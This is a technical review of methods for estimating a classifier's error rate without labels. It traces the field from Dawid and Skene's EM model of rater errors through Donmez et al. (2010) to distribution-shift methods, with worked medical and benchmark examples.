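# Estimating a classifier's error without labels: from Donmez et al. (2010) to methods based on distribution shift

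## What it means to estimate error without labels

Unsupervised risk estimation means estimating how often a trained classifier makes mistakes on new, unlabelled inputs. A classifier is a function that assigns each input (a scan, a sentence, a customer's record) to one of a fixed number of classes. One usually measures its error by comparing its outputs with the correct answers on a test set. Without those answers, one has only the classifier, which stays fixed, the new inputs, the classifier's outputs on them, and sometimes labelled data from another source.

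Donmez, Lebanon and Balasubramanian (2010) first stated the problem formally in *Unsupervised Supervised Learning I*. In one of their examples, several hospitals each train a diagnostic model on private records and release only the model, and an outsider with undiagnosed cases wants to know how good each model is. In other fields labels exist but come late. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that a lender learns of a default only months after granting the loan. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) describe a further difficulty with medical imaging in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. The brightness of a point in a magnetic resonance image usually has no fixed physical meaning, so a model trained on one hospital's scanner may fail on another's, and the second hospital may have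 no expert free to annotate scans and find out. The second hospital can't rely on a model's general reputation either, since the performance of chest X-ray models varies widely between institutions, according to *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026).

### Terms

Write x for an input, y for its true label and f(x) for the classifier's prediction. A loss function L(y, f(x)) puts a price on each prediction, and the *risk* of f is its expected loss:

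R(f) = E[L(y, f(x))],

where the average runs over pairs (x, y) from some distribution p(x, y). Most of the literature uses the 0/1 loss, which charges 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk is then simply the error rate, one minus the accuracy. Since the definition contains a distribution, a classifier has no error rate of its own, only an error rate on some population. The *source* is the distribution from which labelled data are available, usually the one that supplied the training set. The *target* is the distribution on which one wants the error and has only inputs.

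The *class prior*, p(y), is the frequency of each true label in a population. The *confusion matrix* gives the probability of each predicted label for each true label. Together they determine the error rate:

R(f) = 1 − Σ p(y) · P(f(x) = y | y),

with the sum running over the classes. Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease, and that a classifier detects 80% of the sick and clears 95% of the healthy. Its error rate is 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 6.5%.

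Many classifiers also output a confidence, which is the probability they assign to the class they predict. A classifier has good *calibration* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. If calibration held on the target, average confidence would equal accuracy, and we could estimate accuracy without labels. But calibration often fails, and modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. Li and colleagues note that when some classes are rare, networks tend to be overconfident when they predict common classes and underconfident when they predict rare ones.

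*Estimation error* is the absolute difference between the estimated and the true accuracy, usually averaged over test sets and given in percentage points. Computing it requires target labels, so researchers test estimators on labelled data, withholding the labels until the estimates have been made.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 chest scans, of which 300 show a certain shadow. A classifier predicts disease when it finds the shadow and health otherwise. Nobody has examined the patients, and the hospital's data are compatible with both of the following cases.

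| Scans | Prediction | True label in world A | True label in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 with the shadow | disease | disease | healthy |
| 700 without it | healthy | healthy | disease |
| Error rate | | 0% | 100% |

The scans, the predictions and any confidence scores are the same in both worlds. An estimator that uses only these must return the same number in both, so it will be off by at least 50 percentage points in one of them. More scans would not help, because even a million would give only a very precise estimate of the share of shadows, 30%, and no information about who is ill. Statisticians say that the error rate is not *identifiable*, meaning that the distribution of the observable data does not determine it uniquely.

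Let a be the share of patients with the shadow who are sick, and b the share of patients without it who are sick. The error rate is 0.3(1 − a) + 0.7b, which can take any value from 0 to 1. Outside knowledge narrows the range. Suppose public health records show that 30% of this population has the disease, so that 0.3a + 0.7b = 0.3. This rules out World B, where 70% are sick, and simplifies the error rate to 0.6(1 − a), which can still be anything from 0% to 60%. At 60%, all 300 people with the shadow are healthy and 300 of the other 700 are sick, so the classifier is wrong about all 600. Even the exact class prior therefore does not determine the error rate without a further assumption about how the errors are distributed.

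Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, give a similar example to the two worlds, using handwritten digits. A model learns to distinguish images of 0 from images of 1, and after training the two digits swap definitions. No one could detect the swap from the images alone. Steinhardt and Liang rule it out by assuming that the classifier fits the labels better as they are currently named than under any permutation of the names. In the hospital example, this would mean choosing world A over world B.

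Medical knowledge lets us reject the second world, because no disease behaves like that, but the unlabelled scans don't contain that knowledge. Every method of unsupervised risk estimation likewise needs an assumption from outside the unlabelled data. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) later proved a general form of this point, which makes the choice of assumption the field's central question.

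### Three kinds of shift

A joint distribution of inputs and labels factors as either p(x)p(y|x) or p(y)p(x|y). The usual names for differences between source and target depend on which factor changes and which stays the same.

Under *covariate shift* the inputs change in frequency, but the probability of a label given an input does not. Take a diagnostic model that errs on 2% of patients under fifty and on 12% of older ones. At the hospital that trained it 80% of patients are under fifty, and its error rate is 4%. At a clinic where only 30% are, and where a patient of a given age with a given scan is exactly as likely to be ill as before, the rate is 9%. (The example supposes that the mix within each age group also stays the same.)

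*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) defines *label shift*, by contrast, as a change in the class prior p(y) while p(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each class, stays the same. In an epidemic, for example, more people are ill, but the illness looks the same as before. If the disease in the earlier example spreads from 10% of patients to 30%, the classifier's error rises from 6.5% to 9.5% with the same confusion matrix. The error rises because the classifier is wrong more often on sick patients than on healthy ones. If it were wrong more often on healthy patients, its error would fall during the epidemic.

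The third possibility is a change in the labelling rule, p(y|x), which the literature on monitoring deployed models calls concept drift. Suppose that a medical body lowers the blood pressure at which doctors diagnose hypertension from 140 to 130, and that a classifier reproduces the old rule perfectly. If 15% of patients have readings between the two thresholds, the classifier's error rate rises from 0 to 15%, although the inputs have not changed. Most estimators assume that this kind of shift does not occur, because there is no alternative. In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) derive an upper bound on target error that allows the source and the target to have different labelling functions. The bound contains a term that cannot be computed without target labels, so in practice they treat the two functions as equal.

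Changes in real data do not fall into neat categories. A new scanner changes the images but not the patients. Leest and colleagues therefore separate changes in the population from changes in how a computer system records it. In their example, a music service predicts which subscribers will leave, partly from how much they listen. Recorded listening may fall because people have lost interest, in which case more of them will leave, or because a faulty database operation has filled in zeros, in which case the number leaving will not rise. The drop in recorded listening can look the same in both cases.

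### Why a held-out source error misleads

Standard practice in machine learning is to set aside some labelled examples during training and report the error on them. This is an excellent estimate of source risk. With 10,000 examples, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy extends at most about one percentage point either way (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*). But the interval accounts only for random sampling from the source. In the covariate-shift example above, the error at the clinic would still be 9%, however precisely the hospital measured its own 4%.

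Even a mild shift can lower accuracy considerably, as Recht and colleagues found when they built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled photographs. They repeated the original procedures as closely as they could, using the same image sources and annotator instructions and, for ImageNet, a similar period of upload. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. A widely used network, ResNet-152, went from 78.3% to 67.0%. The newest models lost the least, whereas they should have lost the most if a decade of tuning had fitted the models to the old test images. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and each additional point of accuracy on the old ImageNet set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one.

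Part of the drop came from the replication itself. To match the difficulty of the images, Recht and his co-workers used the share of annotators who accepted a label for an image, which they estimated from about ten people per image. With so few annotators, some ambiguous images scored well by luck and were included. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, repeated the measurement with forty annotators per image and found average acceptance of 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The correction matters a good deal to anyone who took the drop as proof that the models were brittle, but it matters less for estimating error. Whatever the cause, the new images were harder, the models erred more on them, and accuracy on the old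 held-out images overstated accuracy on the new ones by more than ten points.

### The standard test sets

Researchers regularly use both re-collected sets, CIFAR-10.1 (2,000 images) and ImageNet-V2 (10,000 images), to test methods that estimate accuracy without labels, along with two other families of test sets.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created shifted test sets by corrupting existing images. ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption, including noise, motion blur, fog and heavy compression, to the ImageNet validation images at five levels of severity, which gives 75 shifts. CIFAR-10-C does the same on a smaller scale. Each corrupted image keeps its original label, so the true accuracy can be computed without new labeling. However, the class prior is identical in all 75 shifts, so they cannot be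 used to test an estimator under label shift.

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled the ten datasets of WILDS to test models under conditions closer to deployment, arguing that robustness to artificial shifts need not carry over to real ones. In some of the datasets, the test data come from places absent in training. The tumour-detection set, for instance, has 455,954 examples from five hospitals, and a model trained on some of the hospitals is tested on another. In other datasets, the same groups appear in both training and test data but in different proportions. In one illustration, a model that classifies land use from satellite images scores 55.3% on the Americas and 32.8% on Africa. Koh and colleagues deliberately chose shifts that cause a large drop in accuracy and left out several real ones that did not, because they wanted to encourage more robust training. This choice biases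 evaluations of error estimators, since a method that always predicts a decline will look better on WILDS than it should.

These sets are still in use. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, compared about ten estimators on corrupted and re-collected images, satellite photographs and other data. The best had an average estimation error of 6.53 percentage points and the runner-up 6.72. An estimator with errors of that size can distinguish a working model from a broken one, but can hardly distinguish a model with 85% accuracy from one with 90%.

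### Two kinds of assumption

The assumptions that researchers have used to get from unlabelled inputs to an error rate fall into two groups.

One group of assumptions concerns structure within the target data. The class prior may be known from disease registries, or several classifiers may make errors that are unrelated given the true label (*conditional independence*), so that their pattern of agreement can be used to estimate their accuracy. These methods need no labelled source data. Donmez and colleagues treat their classifiers as black boxes that might have come from any training set, or from none. The method therefore doesn't need to account for differences between source and target, but it does depend on the target having the assumed structure.

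The other group of methods assumes a stable link between a labelled source and the target. Covariate shift and label shift are assumptions of this kind, since each holds one conditional distribution fixed. A looser assumption is that a given confidence level corresponds to the same accuracy in the source and the target. These methods can use real labels to connect class names to inputs, but the assumed link may not hold. Garg and colleagues observe that networks calibrated on source data are seldom calibrated on new domains, and Mishra and Liu report that existing estimates are often too high under large shifts, when they are most needed.

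A small demonstration that Leest and colleagues ran on the music service suggests that a wrong link can be worse than none. They estimated the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1 that suits rare classes, in two ways. Importance weighting assumes covariate shift and gives more weight to labelled source customers who resemble the current ones. Optimal transport assumes that only the recording has changed, so it pairs current customers with source customers and uses their labels. When customers' behaviour really changed, the error was 0.01 for weighting, 0.41 for transport and 0.12 for assuming no change in the score. When the fault lay in the database, the errors were 0.16, 0.05 and 0.09 respectively. The demonstration used simulated faults and a single dataset, but the reversal is what one would expect from the two-worlds argument.

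Unlabelled data can sometimes show that an assumption is false. Under label shift, the target inputs must be a mixture of the source classes in new proportions, so a large group of scans unlike those of either class would refute that assumption. But inputs alone, however many there are, cannot refute the assumption that p(y|x) has stayed the same.

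## Error rates from predictions alone: Dawid and Skene (1979) to Donmez et al. (2010)

In early work on this problem, the classifiers were doctors. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) set out to estimate how often individual doctors misjudge patients when nobody knows the correct judgement. In their example, five anaesthetists rated the fitness of 45 patients for surgery on a four-point scale. All five worked from the same standard forms, but their ratings sometimes disagreed. One of them rated every form three times, several weeks apart.

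Dawid and Skene's model treats each patient's true category as an unobserved variable that explains the ratings, which makes it a latent-label model. Its unknowns are the class prior p(y) and one confusion matrix for each doctor. It also assumes that the doctors' ratings are conditionally independent given the true category. The probability that k doctors give a patient the ratings r₁, …, r_k is then

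p(r₁, …, r_k) = Σ_y p(y) · P₁(r₁ | y) · … · P_k(r_k | y).

The sum covers every category the patient might belong to, since the true one is unknown. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all patients, and the maximum-likelihood estimates are the prior and confusion matrices that make the observed ratings most probable.

### The EM algorithm

Filling in the confusion matrices by counting requires the patients' true categories, which are unknown. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm therefore starts from a rough guess and alternates between working out each patient's probable category from the matrices and re-estimating the matrices from those probable categories.

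1. Guess each patient's category, for instance by majority vote, and count up a first class prior and a first set of confusion matrices.
2. For each patient and each category, multiply the prior of that category by the probability, for each doctor, of the rating the doctor actually gave. Rescale the products so that they sum to 1. They are now the probabilities that the patient belongs to each category. (This is the E-step.)
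3. Recompute the prior as the average of these probabilities over all patients, and recompute the confusion matrices by counting again, with each patient counted fractionally in every category. (This is the M-step.)
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Write w_i(y) for the probability that patient i belongs to category y, and r_ij for the rating by doctor j. The steps are then, as in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), which applies them to language models in the role of annotators,

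w_i(y) ∝ p(y) · Π_j P_j(r_ij | y),

p(y) = (1/n) Σ_i w_i(y),

P_j(r | y) = Σ_{i: r_ij = r} w_i(y) / Σ_i w_i(y).

No round can lower the likelihood, but progress may take many rounds. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure".

*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) includes a data set small enough to work through by hand. Three radiologists read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, and noted whether the lining of the lungs had thickened. At least two of the three saw thickening in 76 men, or 4.5%. Measured against this majority vote, the readers missed 14.5%, 25% and 15.8% of the affected men, respectively, and raised false alarms on 1.4%, 3.7% and 1.3% of the others. Starting from these rates, the first E-step gives the probabilities in the last column.

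| Readers 1, 2, 3 | Men | Probability of thickening |
|---|---|---|
| − − − | 1,513 | 0.03% |
| + − − | 23 | 11% |
| − + − | 59 | 2% |
| − − + | 21 | 10% |
| + + − | 12 | 90% |
| + − + | 19 | 98% |
| − + + | 11 | 90% |
| + + + | 34 | 99.97% |

Readers 1 and 2 flagged twelve men whom reader 3 did not. For each of these men, the product is 0.045 × 0.855 × 0.75 × 0.158, about 0.0046, if he is affected, and 0.955 × 0.014 × 0.037 × 0.987, about 0.0005, if he is not. The odds are roughly nine to one, so the algorithm counts each man as 90% affected, whereas the majority vote had counted him as 100% affected. A lone positive from reader 2 is weaker evidence than one from reader 1 or 3, because reader 2 raises more false alarms.

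In the M-step the probabilities add up to 79.7 affected men instead of 76, and reader 1's miss rate rises from 14.5% to 17.4%. Further rounds raise both figures. Walter and Irwig's maximum-likelihood estimates are a prevalence of 5.4%, miss rates of 23.5%, 35.6% and 25.1%, and false-alarm rates of 1.1%, 3.5% and 1.0%. The majority vote had understated all three readers' miss rates. By the final estimates, about 91 men were affected, but at most one reader reported thickening in about 17 of them, so the vote counted those 17 as healthy.

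The miss rates are imprecise, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, because so few men were affected. Walter and Irwig also point out that readers 1 and 3, who look equally good, may just have made the same mistakes. Ratings from three readers are not enough to check this. With two categories and k readers, there are 2k + 1 unknowns (two error rates per reader and the prevalence), and the frequencies of the possible rating patterns provide 2^k − 1 independent numbers. One reader provides 1 number for 3 unknowns, two provide 3 for 5, and three provide 7 for 7, which leaves none for testing whether the model fits. A fourth reader leaves six for that test.

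The 1979 method had theoretical gaps even with enough readers. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) notes that Dawid and Skene did not establish whether the parameters are identifiable, and that the likelihood may have several peaks, so EM can stop at the wrong one. According to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), others later proved identifiability, first for two classes with one accuracy per annotator and then for many classes, using the joint frequencies of three annotators' answers. In practice, EM also often estimates a probability as exactly 0 or 1, which can imply, for example, that a doctor never makes a certain mistake. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, found such values in the original paper. Their software avoids them by adding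 the equivalent of eight imaginary earlier ratings, 60% of them correct, to each row of each confusion matrix. Its page on CRAN, the public archive of R packages, shows a fit to the anaesthetists' ratings that puts about 38%, 41%, 14% and 7% of patients in the four categories.

The model's raters can be classifiers as well as people. *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022) used the model to estimate the sensitivity and specificity of seizure detectors. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied it to two language models that classified programmers' comments about their use of AI. Two raters are too few by the count above, and the researchers started EM from 400 human annotations and added a prior that favoured correct answers. The estimates depend on the annotations and the prior wherever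 the language models' outputs don't determine the error rates.

### Two diagnostic tests in two populations

A clinic evaluating a new diagnostic test usually has only one established test to compare it with, and that test also makes mistakes. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, used a second population in place of a third rater. They assumed that each test has the same error rates in both populations and that the disease is more common in one of them. The six unknowns are a false-positive and a false-negative rate for each test and the prevalence in each population. Each population supplies a two-by-two table of results with three independent numbers, which gives six numbers for the six unknowns.

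Hui and Walter's example compared the Tine test for tuberculosis with the standard Mantoux test. In a school district in the southern United States, 14 of 555 people were positive on both tests, 528 were negative on both, and 13 had conflicting results. In a Missouri sanatorium the figures were 887, 367 and 68 out of 1,322. They estimated from these counts alone that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease. They put the false-negative rates at 3.4% for Mantoux and 3.1% for Tine, and the false-positive rates at 0.7% and 1.6%.

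A second solution, with the labels "sick" and "healthy" swapped, fits the same counts perfectly. Each prevalence θ becomes 1 − θ, and each pair of false-positive and false-negative rates (α, β) becomes (1 − β, 1 − α). Steinhardt and Liang illustrated this exchange of class names with handwritten digits. Hui and Walter rule out the second solution by requiring the two error rates of the standard test to sum to less than 1, as they must for any test of practical value.

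The conditional-independence assumption is more doubtful here than Hui and Walter allowed. They consider it reasonable for tests that work on unrelated principles, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but Mantoux and Tine are both skin tests, and an infected patient whose skin reacts weakly could test negative on both. Such shared misses would make the estimated false-negative rates too low. The sanatorium study had also applied both tests to 362 patients whose tuberculosis was proved by bacterial culture, and had found false-negative rates of 3.0% and 3.3%, each with a standard error of about 0.9 points. Hui and Walter's estimates are well within that margin of these rates, so there is no sign that shared misses had a large effect.

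*Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) lists the requirements of what epidemiologists now call the Hui–Walter paradigm: at least two populations, at least two tests, sensitivity and specificity that are constant across populations, and conditional independence. Sensitivity and specificity are constant if the populations differ only by label shift.

### One classifier and a known class prior

Three raters, or two raters and two populations, are needed when the class prior is one of the unknowns. Donmez and colleagues take the prior as given, and this lets them estimate the error of a single classifier. Besides diseases with public registries, they have in mind handwriting recognition, where the frequency of each letter in English is easy to compute. Their log-likelihood for one classifier is

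ℓ(θ) = Σ_i log Σ_y p(y) · P_θ(ŷ_i | y),

where ŷ_i is the prediction on input i and θ stands for the confusion matrix. As in the model for doctors, the inner sum removes the unknown label. Everything else in the formula is either an output of the classifier or the known prior. Once the maximum is found, the estimated risk follows from the estimated confusion matrix.

With two classes, however, a single classifier's predictions give one informative number, the share of inputs assigned to class 2, while the confusion matrix has two unknowns. Donmez et al. (2010) remove one unknown with a symmetric error model, which assumes that the classifier is right with the same probability θ whatever the true class, so θ is its accuracy. With l classes, each of the l − 1 wrong labels has probability (1 − θ)/(l − 1).

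For two classes the maximum has a closed form. Let p be the prior of class 1, and suppose the classifier predicts class 2 for m of n inputs. Such predictions are either mistakes on class 1 or correct answers on class 2, so their expected share is

p(1 − θ) + (1 − p)θ = p − θ(2p − 1).

Setting this equal to m/n and solving for θ gives

θ̂ = (p − m/n) / (2p − 1).

If 75% of the inputs belong to class 1 and the classifier assigns 35% to class 2, its estimated accuracy is (0.75 − 0.35)/0.5 = 0.80. Out of 1,000 inputs, a classifier with 80% accuracy on each class would assign 350 to class 2, of which 150 would be errors from the 750 inputs in class 1 and 200 would be correct assignments from the 250 in class 2.

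The estimate depends heavily on the symmetry assumption. In the hospital where 30% of scans showed a shadow and 30% of patients were ill, the known prior still allowed any error rate from 0% to 60%. Adding symmetry gives an accuracy of (0.7 − 0.3)/0.4 = 1, which is an error rate of 0%.

### Precision and the effect of a wrong prior

The only random quantity in the formula is m/n, a binomial proportion. If q is its expected value, the standard error of the estimated accuracy is

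√(q(1 − q)/n) / |2p − 1|.

With 500 inputs and q = 0.35 this is 0.021/0.5, or about 0.04. Now let the prior be 0.55 and keep the accuracy at 0.80. The share assigned to class 2 becomes 0.47, and the standard error rises to 0.022/0.1, or about 0.22. At p = 0.5 the formula divides by zero, because a classifier with symmetric errors then assigns half the inputs to each class whether it is perfect or useless. (The variance formula in the paper gives nearly the same standard errors, although it weights the two outputs by the class prior where their own frequencies belong.)

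For comparison, 500 labelled inputs would give a standard error of 0.018. Unlabelled inputs are therefore much less informative than labelled ones, to a degree that depends on the prior. The 500 unlabelled inputs are as informative as about 88 labelled ones at p = 0.75, and about three at p = 0.55. In simulations by Donmez and colleagues, the estimates varied about as much as expected. For a classifier with a true accuracy of 0.75 and a prior of 0.75, single runs gave estimates of 0.66 from 100 inputs, 0.81 from 250 and 0.77 from 500.

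More data does not correct a wrong prior. If the true prior is 0.80 and the accuracy is 0.75, the classifier assigns 35% of a very large sample to class 2. The closed form then gives the following estimates for different assumed priors.

| Assumed prior | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated accuracy | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

An assumed prior that is too close to one half causes a larger error in the estimate than one that is too far from it, because the denominator 2p − 1 shrinks. Donmez and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they simulated this case with up to 200 inputs. They describe the method as robust to small errors in the prior, which is true when the classes are very unequal. Near the true prior, an error of one percentage point moves the accuracy estimate by about (2θ − 1)/(2p − 1) points in the opposite direction. For a classifier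 with 80% accuracy, that is a tolerable 1.2 points at p = 0.75 but 6 points at p = 0.55. Methods for label shift use the same relation in reverse, to find an unknown prior from a known confusion matrix.

### Unequal errors and the second population

The closed form assumes that a classifier is equally accurate on both classes, which is seldom true in practice. Suppose the accuracies are a₁ = 0.9 on class 1 and a₂ = 0.5 on class 2, with p = 0.75. The true accuracy is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.80. The classifier assigns 0.075 + 0.125 = 0.20 of the inputs to class 2, so the closed form gives (0.75 − 0.20)/0.5 = 1.1, an estimated accuracy of 110%.

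An impossible number at least gives the failure away. If the class accuracies are 0.85 and 0.65, the true accuracy is again 0.80, but the estimate is 0.95, which looks like good news. In general the closed form is off by

2p(1 − p)(a₁ − a₂) / (2p − 1),

which at p = 0.75 is three quarters of the difference between the class accuracies. Since training on unequal classes tends to favour the common one, the estimate will more often be too high than too low. Donmez and colleagues warn that the symmetric formula can mislead and may even give negative values, and they recommend the full confusion matrix when errors are unequal.

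Estimating the full confusion matrix again requires more information than the predictions provide. Donmez et al. prove in their Lemma 6 that predictions on a single population determine only the difference p·a₁ − (1 − p)·a₂, not the accuracy. All pairs (a₁, a₂) on one straight line fit the predictions equally well, and along that line the accuracy can vary by as much as twice the smaller class prior. In the hospital example the smaller prior was 0.3, so the accuracy could vary by as much as 60 percentage points.

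Their remedy, Proposition 7, is to run the same classifier on a second population with a different known prior. If the confusion matrix is the same in both, each population gives one line, and the true pair lies where the lines cross. Suppose the priors of class 1 are 0.75 and 0.40, and the classifier predicts class 1 for 80% of the first population and 66% of the second. The two equations are

0.75a₁ + 0.25(1 − a₂) = 0.80,

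0.40a₁ + 0.60(1 − a₂) = 0.66.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.35(a₁ + a₂ − 1) = 0.14, so a₁ + a₂ = 1.4. Substituting this into either equation gives a₁ = 0.9 and a₂ = 0.5. These are the rates for the classifier that had seemed to be 110% accurate. Its accuracy is 0.80 in the first population and 0.66 in the second. With 500 inputs from each population, the standard error of the first figure is about 0.04, so dropping the symmetry assumption does not reduce precision here. But if the priors had been 0.75 and 0.70, the two lines would have been almost parallel, and small errors in the predicted shares would have moved their crossing point a long way.

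Donmez and colleagues suggest using two hospitals or two regions as the populations. This is Hui and Walter's design with known prevalences in place of a second test, and it also relies on the confusion matrix being the same in both populations. If the second hospital uses a different scanner or sees the disease at a later stage, the matrix changes, and two equations are not enough to detect the change.

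### When the estimates converge to the truth

An estimator is consistent if it converges to the true value as the data grow. Maximum-likelihood estimators are consistent under standard conditions, and Donmez and colleagues show that identifiability is the only one of these conditions in doubt in this setting. They prove identifiability for symmetric errors when the class prior is not uniform and every classifier's accuracy is above chance (1/l for l classes) and below 1. If the error rates of several classifiers are estimated jointly, the classifiers must also be conditionally independent given the true label.

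The proof is by induction on the number of classifiers. A single classifier predicts class i with probability

[θ(l·p(y = i) − 1) + 1 − p(y = i)] / (l − 1).

Whenever the prior of class i differs from 1/l, this probability changes with θ, so two different accuracies cannot produce the same distribution of outputs. Suppose the result holds for k classifiers, and that two different lists of k + 1 accuracies produce the same distribution of outputs. The first k accuracies in each list then produce the same distribution of the first k outputs, so by assumption they are identical, and the lists can differ only in the last accuracy. But changing that accuracy leaves the distribution unchanged only if all l classes are equally probable given every pattern of predictions by the first k classifiers. When k better-than-chance classifiers all predict the most common class, that class is more probable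 than the others, so a second list cannot exist.

The better-than-chance requirement is unnecessary in this argument. If all classes were equally probable after every pattern of predictions, they would be equally probable on average, so the prior would be uniform, contrary to the first requirement. A known unequal prior already distinguishes the true solution from its mirror image, in which the class names are swapped and good classifiers appear bad. But when the prior is uniform or unknown, something like the better-than-chance requirement is necessary.

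For several classifiers with full confusion matrices, Donmez and colleagues give a counting argument, rather than a proof, that the solution is unique. The number of equations grows exponentially with the number of classifiers, while the number of unknowns grows much more slowly, and a system with so many more equations than unknowns is unlikely to have more than one solution.

### Estimating several classifiers together

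With conditionally independent classifiers, the joint log-likelihood is

ℓ(θ₁, …, θ_k) = Σ_i log Σ_y p(y) · Π_j P_θj(ŷ_ij | y),

where ŷ_ij is the prediction of classifier j on input i. This is Dawid and Skene's likelihood with the class prior held at its known value. It has no closed-form maximum, so Donmez and colleagues use EM or gradient methods. With symmetric errors the M-step is very simple: the new accuracy of each classifier is the average probability that its predictions were right. The same likelihood can take in classifiers that skip some inputs, as well as a few labelled examples if there are any.

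Joint estimation is more precise because the other classifiers' predictions are evidence about the missing label. If three classifiers are each 75% accurate and all predict a class whose prior is also 75%, the odds in favour of that class rise from 3:1 to 81:1, a probability of 98.8%. With enough classifiers, nearly every label becomes this certain, and estimating accuracy is then almost as easy as it would be with the true labels. In simulations with the same accuracies and prior, the estimation error fell as classifiers were added, and with ten of them it was about as low as with labelled data.

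In those simulations, the standard error for a single classifier and 200 inputs is 0.07 without labels and 0.03 with them, which leaves limited room for improvement. The gain is much greater when the classes are nearly equal in size and the closed form is almost useless. But the estimate then depends almost entirely on the pattern of agreement between classifiers, and so on the assumption of conditional independence.

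### Tests on real annotators and classifiers

The first real data came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers decided whether one sentence follows from another in one task, and which of two events happened first in the other. For each task, Donmez and colleagues chose five workers of differing accuracy and kept the items that all five had answered, 100 for the sentences and 190 for the events. Using the symmetric model, they found that the estimation error fell towards zero as items were added and generally fell as workers were added. Including a worker who was right only 44% of the time on the events task did not harm the estimates.

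The known prior can have contributed little to this success, so nearly all the information must have come from the workers' agreement. The prior was 0.50 for the sentences, where the closed form does not exist, and 0.56 for the events, where the standard error for a single worker would have been about 0.3. Each group of five also included at least two workers with accuracies of 0.85 or more, which random groups might not have.

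The next test used Ringnorm, an artificial two-class problem with 20 input dimensions. Donmez and colleagues split the data into five sets of principal components (perpendicular directions along which the data vary), trained one support vector machine on each, and estimated all five accuracies jointly from up to 1,400 unlabelled points. They repeated this with classifiers of different quality.

| True accuracies | Estimation error |
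|---|---|
| 0.82, 0.84, 0.82, 0.88, 0.83 | 0.005 to 0.035 |
| 0.47, 0.74, 0.47, 0.75, 0.81 | 0.05 to 0.11 |
| 0.66, 0.66, 0.71, 0.78, 0.79 | 0.13 to 0.14 |
| 0.58, 0.47, 0.50, 0.45, 0.60 | 0.15 to 0.22 |

They conclude that the method works with strong classifiers, tolerates a few weak ones, and deteriorates when most are weak. The third row does not fit this account well. All five of its classifiers beat chance, yet the error is larger than in the second row, where two do not. The error also stays between 0.13 and 0.14 however many points are used, which suggests a false assumption more than a shortage of data. Conditional independence is probably not the false assumption, because within each Ringnorm class the inputs spread equally in all directions, and perpendicular components of such data are independent. The assumption that each classifier has the same error rate on both classes is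 more likely to be false, because one class is spread twice as widely as the other and nothing makes the two rates equal.

The most realistic experiment used Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, 75% of them positive. Donmez and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 300 reviews from one category and estimated their error on 1,000 unlabelled reviews from another. They also trained 20 classifiers on 1,000 messages, each to recognise one newsgroup, and estimated their errors on 15,000 more. In both experiments they used the full confusion matrix, because the errors were too far from symmetric. The table gives the estimation error, averaged over 50 random splits.

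| Estimate based on | Books | DVDs | Kitchen | Electronics | Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.028 |
| Each classifier separately | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| All classifiers jointly | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 | – |

Both unlabelled estimates are far more accurate than the training error, but the training error is a weak baseline. A linear classifier trained on fewer reviews than it has words can usually fit its training set almost perfectly. Its training error is then close to zero, so the estimation error in the first row is roughly the error rate on the new category. The error on held-out reviews from the original category would have been a fairer baseline, but the paper does not report it.

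The good results for separate estimation are also hard to explain. By Lemma 6, a single population does not determine the full confusion matrix, and Donmez and colleagues do not say how they chose among the values that fit equally well. For the newsgroups the choice matters little, because each classifier's own class makes up only 5% of the messages and the accuracy can vary by at most 0.10. For the reviews it can vary by up to 0.50. An estimation error of 0.04 must therefore depend partly on a starting point, a constraint or some other detail of the calculation, and the error may not be as small on other data.

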